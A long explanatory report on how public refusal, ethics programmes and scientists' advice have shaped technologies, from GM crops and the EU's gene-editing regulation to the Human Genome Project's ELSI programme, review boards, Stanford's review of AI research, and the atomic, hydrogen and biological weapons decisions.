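Foreign buyers also influenced what North American farmers could plant. In the early 2000s Monsanto was close to selling wheat that tolerated its weedkiller Roundup. Japanese and European millers said they did not want it, and the Canadian Wheat Board, which sold the prairie crop abroad, feared losing customers. Many farmers who grew GM soya opposed GM wheat, because grain elevators and trains mix wheat from different farms and buyers might reject all of it. Monsanto shelved the wheat in May 2004.

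The company also pointed out that the market was shrinking because farmers were planting less spring wheat. Both reasons probably mattered, but a later case suggests how much influence buyers can have. Argentina approved a drought-tolerant GM wheat in 2020, then held back commercial sales until Brazil, its main customer, agreed to accept it. Wheat is more exposed to this pressure than soya because people eat most of it directly, while most soya goes to animal feed.

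Campaigners had an even clearer success with seeds engineered to be sterile. In 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and a cotton-seed company, Delta and Pine Land, patented a way to make a crop whose seeds would not sprout, so farmers could not have saved seed for the next year and would have had to buy more. A campaign group named it "Terminator". The president of the Rockefeller Foundation urged Monsanto to give up the idea, and in October 1999 the company promised not to sell sterile seeds. In 2000 the countries in the UN's biodiversity convention recommended against field tests and commercial use, and no company has sold such seeds.

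This case counts as "stopped" on the scale of effect, and deliberation came well before use. But the companies gave up less than it seems, because the method was unproven in the field and they could already use patents and contracts to stop farmers replanting seed. Farmers who grow hybrid maize also buy new seed every year anyway, since saved seed yields poorly.

### What farmers plant now

Refusal in Europe did not stop farmers elsewhere from planting genetically modified crops. Farmers worldwide planted a record 216 million hectares of them in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. The figures below for Argentina and Canada come from Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops*.

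| Place | GM crops, million hectares | Year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | about 75 | 2025 |
| Brazil | 70 | 2025 |
| Argentina | 23.8 | 2024 |
| Canada | 11.7 | 2024 |
| European Union | about 0.07 | 2025 |

USDA's *Corn planted acreage down 3% from 2025* (2026) reports that in the United States, GM varieties cover 92% of the maize area and 94% of the area of the main type of cotton, and that 95% of soya is herbicide-resistant. The EU has roughly one in every 3,000 hectares of GM crops worldwide. Spain has about 95% of the EU's GM area and Portugal has the rest, all planted with a single insect-resistant maize first grown in 1998. Spanish plantings have halved since 2013. Guerrero calls this maize obsolete and expects little growth, because it is useful only where the corn borer, a pest, is a problem.

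Farmers grow a narrower range of GM crops than early enthusiasts expected. Inf'OGM, a French organisation critical of GM crops, reports that soya, maize, cotton and oilseed rape made up 99.2% of the GM area in the four leading countries in 2024. European refusal may have contributed by making companies reluctant to develop GM versions of foods that people eat directly.

### Europe's new rules for gene-edited plants

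The EU has decided to treat many gene-edited plants more leniently than its highest court did in 2018. According to the European Commission, the new regulation was adopted on 17 June 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, with the old rules remaining in force until then.

The regulation creates two categories of edited plants, summarised in the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. These plants will be exempt from most GM rules once officials have verified their status. Other edited plants fall into category 2, which keeps risk assessment, labelling and each country's right to ban cultivation. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

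A plant cannot be in category 1, however small the edit, if it tolerates weedkillers or makes a substance known to kill insects. These are the most common traits in GM crops grown in the United States. The long argument over GM crops therefore seems to have influenced even a law meant to loosen the rules.

The regulation also removes much of shoppers' power to refuse genetically modified crops. Seed bags for category 1 plants must carry a label, so farmers can choose, but food made from the plants need not. Shoppers who want to avoid them will mostly have to buy organic. In EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), opponents accuse the Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. The campaign site GMWatch reported in September 2026 that Slovakia had asked the EU's highest court to review the regulation, and that a German organic plant-breeding association and others had brought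 a separate case (*Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*).

### Whether refusal was worth its cost

In *Innovation and biotechnology* (2025), Smyth and Pavlovich argue that political opposition derailed a technology with fifty years of safe use. They blame bans and heavy regulation for depriving hundreds of millions of people, especially in Africa, of better crops. They are right about the safety of eating GM food. In 2016 a committee of the American academies found no sound evidence that approved GM foods were less safe than others, and European regulators found no sign of harm in the 2022 monitoring data on GM maize grown in Spain. Refusal has also had serious consequences. In 2002 Zambia turned away GM maize sent as food aid during a severe food shortage.

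The claim that refusing GM crops has worsened hunger is harder to accept. War and poverty keep people hungry in countries with and without GM crops, and most of the land planted with GM crops produces animal feed, oil and fibre. The claim is strongest for crops that companies and institutes might have developed for poor farmers if they had expected permission to sell them, but nobody knows how many there would have been.

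Opponents can also reply that the dispute was about more than whether the food was safe to eat. Participants in GM Nation? distrusted the companies' motives. The campaign against sterile seeds was about who controls a farmer's next crop. In the British field trials, the harm to wildlife came from the way farmers used weedkillers, not from the inserted gene. Food safety tests cannot resolve these concerns. The new EU regulation reflects part of this argument, since it requires developers to declare relevant patents and the Commission to study how patents affect breeders.

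This reply works well against weedkiller-tolerant soya owned by a large company, but badly against Golden Rice. Scientists engineered Golden Rice to provide vitamin A, and its developers arranged for poor farmers to grow it and save the seed without paying a licence fee. Opponents still campaigned against it. The Philippines approved it for growing in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024.

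## Ethics review built into research programmes

Opponents of GM crops mostly acted from outside the laboratory. Some research programmes have tried to make ethical deliberation part of the research, either by funding it from the science budget or by requiring scientists to go through it before they receive approval or money. For two decades the US Congress also had an office that studied new technologies for it. These arrangements differ mainly in when the deliberation happens and whether anyone can refuse a project.

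| Arrangement | Who deliberates | When | Power over the research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genome ethics programme, from 1990 | Scholars who win grants | Alongside the science | None |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995 | Analysts working for Congress | Before legislators decide | None |
| Social scientists in laboratories, from the 2000s | A visiting social scientist and the laboratory's own researchers | During experiments | None |
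| Committees for research on people, from the 1960s | Mostly members of the same institution | Before a study starts | Can refuse approval |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, from 2020 | Professors from many disciplines | Before the funder releases a grant | Can hold up the money, but the funder has the final say |

### Ethics research beside the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and finished reading the sequence of human DNA in 2003. James Watson, its first director at NIH, had opposed the restrictions at Asilomar. In October 1988 he told a press conference that part of the budget would pay for research on the project's effects on society. The resulting programme was called ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. According to NHGRI (2014), the NIH institute that runs ELSI, one of the programme's later directors wrote that it started "almost as an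 afterthought".

*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) recounts that NIH gave ELSI research 3% of its genome budget at first and 5% from 1991. Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, which also sponsored the genome project, set aside 3% after Senator Al Gore pressed one of its officials. In 2021 the NIH share was still just over 5%, or $23 million out of $437 million.

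Most of the money went to scholars who applied for grants to study topics such as privacy, insurance, genetic testing and the history of eugenics. A working group of experts steered the programme, set up task forces and drafted policy options. Neither the scholars nor the working group could delay sequencing.

The working group did not last. Early in 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed its plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. The group's chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in protest and accused the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied silencing anyone but said that the group's autonomy had limits because it was "not a free-standing commission". The sociologist Troy Duster, who replaced Andrews temporarily, called the 95-to-5 funding split between sequencing and the study of its social consequences absurd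 and suggested an even split instead.

Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy then commissioned an outside evaluation. The evaluators thought the group's mandate was too broad for any single body and recommended moving national policy to a committee under the health secretary. The remaining members resigned, and by 1997 the group had stopped giving advice. Its successors mostly reviewed grants and suggested priorities. Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins was getting rid of an inconvenient critic or the work moved to bodies better placed to do it. New federal committees took up genetics policy, but few were truly independent of NIH.

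The Human Genome Project's Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) programme had more influence on later law than on the project itself. The best-known success credited to it is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information but does not cover life or disability insurance. Many other people campaigned for the law, so it is hard to say how much difference the programme made.

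In an earlier, better-documented case, an ELSI task force on insurance sent its recommendations to the White House group planning health reform, which included them in its 1993 bill. The bill failed, but a 1996 law barred insurers from treating a genetic test result as a pre-existing condition in someone who was not ill. The working group behind the task force broke up within months of that law.

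ELSI research also improved consent forms and informed NIH's rules on sharing genetic data, which changed how scientists treated the people whose DNA they studied. None of the achievements that Dolan and colleagues list slowed the sequencing or changed its direction. That is a smaller failing than it sounds, because the main fears concerned what insurers and employers would do with the results, and legislation was the right way to deal with them. The legislation also came before cheap genetic testing was common.

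### Advice to Congress

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. Anderson (2025) explains in *Choosing Our Technological Futures* that the office was based on the idea that a technology is a social choice, which people can slow, modify or stop. Analysts had to forecast how a technology would develop and then how society would change in response. Benefit-cost analysis, the rival method, expresses every effect in money and leaves out whatever has no price. Technology assessment included political and ethical effects, but it did not give legislators a single number to compare.

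Collingridge doubted that anyone could forecast a technology's effects early enough to be useful. In the 1970s some researchers tried to test this by assessing old technologies using only the information available when they were new. A researcher might examine, for example, whether an early assessment of nuclear power would have revealed the lack of long-term storage for its waste. The historian Lynn White Jr. questioned whether technology assessment was feasible at all.

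The office could only advise, and its influence is hard to trace. It discussed ethical and social issues in its 1988 report on the planned genome project, as did the National Academy of Sciences, and Watson announced the ethics programme later that year. It also warned that year about the refusal to fund IVF research, with no visible effect for another five years. As with the Spanish consultations, the cheap and uncontroversial idea had more success. Few people objected to setting aside a few per cent of a new budget, but funding IVF research meant a fight over abortion.

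The new Republican majority in Congress ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Anderson writes that the office had been politicised from the start and that people increasingly saw it as a tool for Democratic policies. He also blames a growing belief that markets weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a technology better than researchers can. Later attempts to revive technology assessment in Congress have had little success.

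### Social scientists in the laboratory

Congress had a chance to start earlier with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. In a 2003 Act, it set up a national research programme and told agencies to integrate work on ethical and societal concerns with the science as far as possible. It also called for public input through citizens' panels and consensus conferences. In *Legislating the Laboratory?*, Phelps and Fisher (2011) point out that the legislation mandated both promotion and precaution, and examine whether these mandates compete in policy and inside a nanomaterials company.

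Erik Fisher, a researcher at Arizona State University, wanted to know whether discussion during research could change what scientists did. He first spent 33 months studying a laboratory, where he developed a set of questions called a decision protocol. A scientist and a visiting social scientist use it together, starting from a decision the scientist faces that week. They discuss the goal, the relevant considerations, what the scientist could do differently, and whom the result might affect. The visitor doesn't bring a list of ethical topics, and the scientist decides whether to change anything.

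*Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, a 2026 study that uses the same method, describes three expected stages. At first, social assumptions influence the work without anyone noticing. Then the researcher becomes aware of them, and finally the researcher may deliberately change something.

Slides published by CSPO, a policy research centre at Arizona State, describe an early case involving carbon nanotubes. The researcher was using ferrocene, a messy catalyst. When asked about alternatives, he could at first think of none, then suggested "maybe ferrofluid". The experiment with ferrocene failed and the one with ferrofluid began to work. He also changed how he disposed of materials, altered his experimental setup and wrote safety rules.

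Fisher then coordinated 30 such studies in 13 countries, in laboratories working on nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neuroscience and other new fields. Each was meant to last twelve weeks. The visitors were free to drop the protocol, and in eight studies they did not use it to structure their conversations.

| What the study recorded | 22 studies that used the protocol | 8 that did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
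| Discussion of societal aspects linked to the visits | 95% | 50% |
| Changes in research practice linked to the visits | 90% | None |

All 11 studies that made frequent use of the protocol recorded changes. The gap between these and the other studies is too large to be chance, but it does not show that the protocol caused the changes. Nobody randomly assigned laboratories to use it, and visitors may have dropped it where the scientists were uncooperative. The visitors also recorded the results of their own work. Every laboratory had a visitor, so the comparison cannot show how often laboratories change their practices without one.

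The changes are fairly concrete. In *STIR*, the project's annual report, Fisher and Guston (2012) describe a researcher who was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. After finding nothing in the wet part of the cycle, he turned to the dry part, an option that had come up during the protocol, and found that they did stick. In another laboratory, several people began wearing lab coats again after a presentation about safety started an argument.

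An environmental engineer described a discussion about disposing of nanomaterials as "a waste of time". Soon afterwards he stopped putting them in the municipal rubbish and called a meeting to decide whether they were hazardous waste. The group could not decide, which suggested a gap in the rules rather than in the laboratory.

A year and a half after one study, the laboratory's director told the visitor that only some changes had lasted. In his view, a change lasted only if it related to what the student wanted from the research. Within laboratories, deliberation redirected some experiments and made some work safer. Changing the direction of nanotechnology as a whole would be harder, because funders and companies decide which materials to develop and what to sell.

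The sociologist Brian Wynne attributes a change of direction in research on transgenic organisms mainly to the public controversy of about 1996 to 2004, during which protesters destroyed field tests. Social scientists had taken part in the debate, but he does not think they were the main cause.

### Committees that can refuse research on people

Scientists who experiment on people face a much stronger check. As the Ada Lovelace Institute explains, research ethics committees have reviewed studies in advance since the 1960s, and they can refuse to approve a proposal unless the researchers change it. American universities call these committees institutional review boards. The boards' principles come from the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

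The committees have power over only a narrow set of questions. Rothstein, Zimmerer and colleagues observe that committees in virtually every country have traditionally concentrated on consent and other protections for participants. Under American policy, boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) quote this rule in *ESR* to show why most AI research escapes review. Boards therefore have no say over an algorithm that might later harm millions of people who never took part in a study.

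Within those limits, ethics review can strongly constrain research, as it has with vaccines. In an ordinary vaccine trial, thousands of people receive either the vaccine or a placebo, and researchers wait to see who catches the disease naturally. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect a small number of volunteers to get an answer sooner. AI Impacts counts at least 60 challenge trials worldwide between 1970 and 2018, or little more than one a year. It attributes their rarity to review boards acting on ethical concerns.

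During the COVID-19 pandemic, nobody ran a challenge trial of a vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials. AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month, saving many thousands of lives and billions or even trillions of dollars. It suggests that regulators are too cautious because they take the blame when something they approve goes wrong, but rarely when they fail to approve something good.

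The estimate is plausible but uncertain. The large trials of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines ran from late July to November 2020, so there were only a few months to save. Researchers would first have had to prepare a suitable strain of the virus and find a safe dose, and regulators would still have wanted safety data from thousands of people. In early 2020 doctors also had no effective treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill.

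Review boards may not be the only reason COVID-19 challenge trials were delayed. AI Impacts doubts that Pfizer or Moderna could have captured much of the value of an earlier vaccine, so the companies had limited reason to press for the trials. The norm against infecting people probably also discouraged many proposals before any board saw them. If so, counting rejections would understate the effect of ethics review. The delay harmed some people whom no review board had a duty to protect.

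### Stanford's review of AI research

Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review to cover the harms to society that human-subjects boards leave out. Applicants to the university's main AI funding programme add a short statement to their proposals describing the risks to society and how they will reduce them. After the funder chooses proposals on scientific merit, at least two professors read each selected proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5. The review panel may ask for changes, and the funder does not release the money until the process is complete.

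In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It sent all six large proposals and ten of the small ones back for a further response. It eventually supported every proposal, although at least one member had wanted to veto several. Bernstein and colleagues report that, for 26 of the 35 small proposals, panellists raised risks the applicants had not mentioned.

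Some of the resulting promises were stronger than others. A team building AI tutors agreed to design them for use with a teacher in the room, which addressed the fear that schools would use them to replace teachers. A team developing a sensor to detect stress at work promised to explain its privacy features in every paper, though an employer who wanted to monitor staff could ignore those papers.

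Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and all of them were willing to go through the process again. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, as did 67% of those whom the panel had asked to respond further. If none of the 12 projects that did not reply had changed, the overall figure would fall to just under 40%. In interviews, which were a stricter test, four of 16 researchers could name something concrete they had changed, and one of them had reorganised the whole project around privacy. Six others were at too early a stage to name a change but expected the review to influence their work.

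The study by Bernstein and colleagues had no control group and no record of the researchers' attitudes beforehand. Some participants had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The results therefore show that researchers found the process tolerable and often useful, but not how their projects would have turned out without it. A funder with more good proposals than its panel can review could find out by choosing at random which ones get a review, then asking outsiders to compare the designs a year later.

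By November 2024 the panel had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals worth $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the AI institute whose grants it reviews. Bias was the most common risk, appearing in 80% of the institute's projects, followed by deliberate misuse in 61%. One team wanted to predict the toxicity of new chemicals and realised that someone could use its tool to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards than the team had offered. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for more advice. Their request led the panel to develop a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

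### How much power and timing mattered

The committees that could refuse approval imposed the strongest constraint. But the laboratory studies show that scientists will make some changes without any threat, especially when these also help their research. Fisher reports that the conversations made research more efficient and creative, and that one laboratory cut nearly 15 hours from a treatment process. Oversight by someone with power is more necessary when a precaution means losing time, money or a publication.

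Late ethics review limits what even a willing researcher can change. One scientist told the Stanford interviewers that the panel's comments might have changed his project, but he had already collected the data. The impact statements that some AI conferences have required come only after the work is finished. The laboratory visitors arrived after the funder had chosen the project, but while the scientist could still change the next experiment. This may explain why they recorded many small changes and no abandoned projects.

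Ethics reviewers have rarely had both a broad remit and strong powers. Human-subjects boards can stop a study but must ignore its wider consequences. Stanford's panel can consider those consequences, but only for projects that want money from a particular programme. Bernstein and colleagues respond to the charge that the panel restricts academic freedom by saying that researchers can look for funding elsewhere. That is a fair defence, but it also means a determined researcher can avoid the review. Britain's embryo regulator is harder to avoid because Parliament made unlicensed work a crime.

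### Whether ethics programmes mainly smooth acceptance

Critics say that programmes like ELSI mostly help the public accept what scientists were going to do anyway. Some commentators think ELSI scholars have little choice but to manufacture acceptance, because they share a budget with the scientists they study. Participants and outside observers called ELSI's funding an "unavoidable political tax". Andrews reported hearing that Watson had told a meeting he wanted a group "that would talk and talk and never get anything done". Andrews, who had resigned in protest, is not a neutral source, but the remark is consistent with the programme's lack of power over the genome project.

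Defenders reply that ELSI scholars were more independent than members of an official committee would have been. The philosopher Eric Juengst called the programme an "un-commission". Any American scholar could compete for a grant, and the winners did not have to agree on a joint report. Some of their work also went against commercial interests. ELSI research informed a federal advisory report that became part of the evidence in a Supreme Court case on gene patents, which had been generally accepted until then. In 2013 the Court ruled that companies cannot patent naturally occurring human DNA. Other critics accuse ELSI scholars of exaggerating speculative harms and causing a backlash against promising research, which would have made acceptance less likely.

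The two sides are partly arguing about the same achievements. The 2008 law's protection against discrimination is real, even though it also helps genome scientists by making people more willing to take genetic tests and join studies. A better test is whether a programme funds work that might reduce demand for the technology, and here the critics have a point. In 2000 the programme's own advisers found very few legal, philosophical or economic analyses among its grants, and too few studies of the wider social effects of genetic knowledge. Dolan and colleagues, who support the programme, suspect that research with no prospect of medical use may still struggle to get funded.

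## Advice against weapons when rivals were feared

Anyone who advises a government against building a weapon has to answer the objection that an enemy may build it first. This objection did not arise with the genome project. American scientists advised against building the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and against biological weapons in the 1960s, and in 1945 some of them tried to limit the use of the atomic bomb. The government followed their advice only on biological weapons.

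### The Franck Report

In June 1945 seven scientists working on the atomic bomb in Chicago urged the government not to drop it on Japan without warning. The physicist James Franck chaired the group, Eugene Rabinowitch drafted its report, and Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, was a member. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. Under this proposal, the United States could then use it against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved.

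The Franck Report warned mainly of a nuclear arms race. It estimated that other countries could overcome the American head start in three or four years, because the basic physics was common knowledge. It argued that only an international agreement could prevent a race, and that a surprise attack on a city would make other countries distrust any American offer to give up the weapon. If no agreement was possible, it advised the United States to hide the bomb for as long as it could, since revealing that it worked would start the race sooner. The forecast was good, as the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years after the report.

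The advice came late, because the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, had already recommended on 1 June using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), Franck took the document to Washington on 12 June, where an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, attached a note objecting that the group had ignored the lives the bomb might save, and that if nobody used it in this war, the world would have no adequate warning about the next one.

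Compton also sat on the Scientific Panel that advised the committee, with fellow physicists Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), they wrote that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. On 21 June the committee reaffirmed its advice.

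Stimson may never have seen the Franck Report itself, but *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) describes a memorandum of 26 June in which an assistant summarised the report's basic arguments for him. The government therefore probably knew of the arguments and rejected them.

### Szilard's petition

Szilard next tried to reach President Truman with a petition. In a covering letter of 4 July, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (Szilard, 1945), he described it as based on "purely moral considerations". The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the first test of the bomb, and has 70 signatures, including his own. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Szilard had originally opposed any use.

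The petition never reached Truman. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) recounts that General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, insisted that it go through official channels, which led to Groves himself. He did not send it to Stimson's office until August, and an assistant there filed it as secret. Military officers also stopped people from circulating it at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of circulating it at Los Alamos. Many workers could not have signed it anyway, because Groves's secrecy rules kept them from knowing they were making a bomb.

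Faster delivery might not have changed much. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms without saying whether Japan could keep its emperor, and the Japanese government did not accept them. So when the United States attacked Hiroshima on 6 August, Truman could have claimed that he had already met most of Szilard's condition.

By then the fear of a German bomb, which had started the project, was out of date. Franck and colleagues wrote that American scientists had pushed for the bomb mainly because Germany might build one. Late in 1944, Allied investigators found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near doing so, and it surrendered in May 1945. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because Germany was not close to having a bomb, but hardly anyone followed him. In a briefing for Truman in April 1945, Groves wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

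Burr reports that historians disagree about whether Truman actually decided to use the bomb or only chose not to override existing plans. The second view seems closer to the events of the summer of 1945. It also helps explain why the scientists' advice had no detectable effect on the use of the bomb, since they had to persuade someone to halt a plan already under way during a war.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

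The hydrogen bomb is a clearer test of how fear of a rival affects ethical advice, because the rival was real and nobody had yet built the weapon. A hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, uses an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fuse. Adding deuterium makes the explosion bigger, limited only by what an aircraft or ship can carry. Truman announced the Soviet atomic test on 23 September 1949. Within two weeks Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an intensive effort to build the Super and stay ahead.

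The commission consulted its scientific advisers, who met under Oppenheimer on 29 and 30 October. The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, so its members thought the weapon they were advising against was feasible. All eight who attended opposed an all-out programme but disagreed about whether American restraint should depend on what the Soviet Union did.

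Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional promise never to build the Super. They wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide", because the only reason to have one was to devastate a vast area. They also argued that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that the United States could answer an attack about as effectively with its many atomic bombs. The last point has some support, because the area a bomb destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful destroys only about 100 times the area.

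The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to renounce it on ethical grounds and invite other countries to make the same pledge. The pledge would not need inspectors, because nobody could be sure a design worked without testing it, and other countries could probably detect a test from outside.

These objections were only partly ethical. The same advisers recommended making atomic weapons available for battlefield use and studying how to produce more nuclear explosive. Conant thought the Super would distract the country from conscription and conventional forces. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the tone of the advice would have been different if the committee had known about the much better design physicists found in early 1951.

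### Truman's decision

The commissioners themselves voted three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb at that time. Their memorandum to Truman, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), estimated that the Soviet Union could probably build one about as quickly as the United States. Henry Smyth, one of the majority, pointed out that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead. Gordon Dean replied that renouncing the weapon would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. He preferred to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first.

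Truman sought a recommendation from Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, who chaired the commission. McGeorge Bundy, a national security adviser in the 1960s, reconstructed what followed in The New York Review of Books (1982). Acheson could not understand why American restraint would lead Stalin to hold back, and Oppenheimer and Conant never gave him solid reasons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that sole Soviet possession of the weapon would be intolerable.

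The three officials met Truman for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb, and they nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice." In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he announced only that the commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* notes that he complained of being "blitzed" by the military but seems to have had little doubt.

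Almost nobody outside the government joined the argument. Even George Kennan, who headed policy planning at the State Department, did not know how many atomic bombs the country had, so he could not judge whether it needed a bigger one. The commissioners had told Truman that public discussion was desirable, but he decided quickly, partly to act before that discussion could develop.

### Whether restraint would have worked

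The physicist Herbert York, who had run a weapons laboratory, later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers' opposition was basically correct. He argued that even if the United States had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, it would have had time to catch up, and its much larger stock of atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime. That Soviet test came in August 1953, nine months after the first American one, but the explosion was only about a twenty-fifth as powerful. The Soviet Union did not test a design comparable to the American one until November 1955.

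Bundy finds this argument convincing technically but not politically, because an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have ruined a president who had chosen to wait. He thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options put before him, but complains that there was a third, a ban on thermonuclear tests along the lines that Fermi and Rabi had suggested. The ban would have left both countries free to do theoretical research. Nobody asked the two physicists to develop the idea, and no official studied it.

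Stalin might well have refused. The American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* dates the expansion of Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb to June 1948, more than a year and a half before Truman's decision. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* reports that Soviet leaders expanded the work because they took information from the spy Klaus Fuchs as proof of an intensive American effort, though none existed at the time. This suggests that fear of a rival drove the Soviet programme too, but also that Soviet leaders might not have believed an American promise. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that they would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

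York's argument for waiting is therefore stronger than the hope that the Soviet Union would follow the American example. Even if the Soviet Union had refused a test ban, proposing one would have delayed the United States by only a few months.

Individual scientists could refuse to help, but this did not stop the work either. Hans Bethe, who led twelve physicists in a public appeal after Truman's announcement, later worked on the bomb. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, said in 1947 that he would no longer share ideas that might help make weapons. Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Call for Ethical Engagement* recounts that two military-funded laboratories then took up cybernetics, the field he had founded.

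### Why biological weapons were easier to give up

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of American stocks and limited research to defence. Scientists had campaigned for this for years, and in 1967 about 5,000 of them petitioned President Johnson about chemical and biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who later supported recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, helped organise the petition. He knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard and could send him papers directly, whereas Szilard had to go through Groves.

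Other events had made the subject embarrassing. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a trial of nerve gas, and people protested against the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In May 1969 Kissinger ordered a review involving the State Department, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the president's science advisers. The science advisers recommended giving up biological weapons. Many civilian officials in the Pentagon also saw little use for them, but the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option.

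The case against biological weapons was largely practical. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, depend on the weather and may infect the wrong side. Tests over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that the weapons could infect people across large areas, but they were redundant for the United States, which already had hydrogen bombs and could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Germs are also much cheaper than nuclear weapons, so proving their value would mainly help poorer countries that wanted a way to threaten American cities.

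Nixon did not give up tear gas or herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. The contrast suggests that military value largely decided which moral objections succeeded. But ethical argument still deserves some credit, because armed forces can keep redundant weapons for decades if nobody makes them justify it, and in this case Nixon decided against the Joint Chiefs.

Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling these weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of its former managers, wrote that he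 and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were just hiding their work better.

American restraint was therefore not reciprocated, but it did little harm to American security, because the country's nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. Oppenheimer's majority had made almost the same argument about the Super in 1949. That argument failed partly because the Joint Chiefs wanted the weapon and few civilians in the Pentagon opposed them, and partly because the Soviet atomic bomb had just come as a surprise.

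### Other weapons that governments abandoned

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists many weapons that governments considered and gave up. Most had practical drawbacks. Radioactive "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned, decayed in storage and was worse than atomic bombs for almost every purpose. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive and would have spread radioactive material if they crashed. Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was far too big for any plausible target.

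Maas warns against concluding that such weapons were never viable and that governments would otherwise have raced to build them. He finds that concern about risk, treaties, international standing or public pressure mattered in a few cases. The warning is reasonable, but the list is weak evidence that moral objection can stop a weapon that a government badly wants. A weapon dropped in favor of a cheaper or better substitute can also be pursued again later. The United States cancelled a cruise missile powered by a nuclear ramjet in 1964, when ballistic missiles could do its job, but Russia announced in October 2025 that it had flown a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

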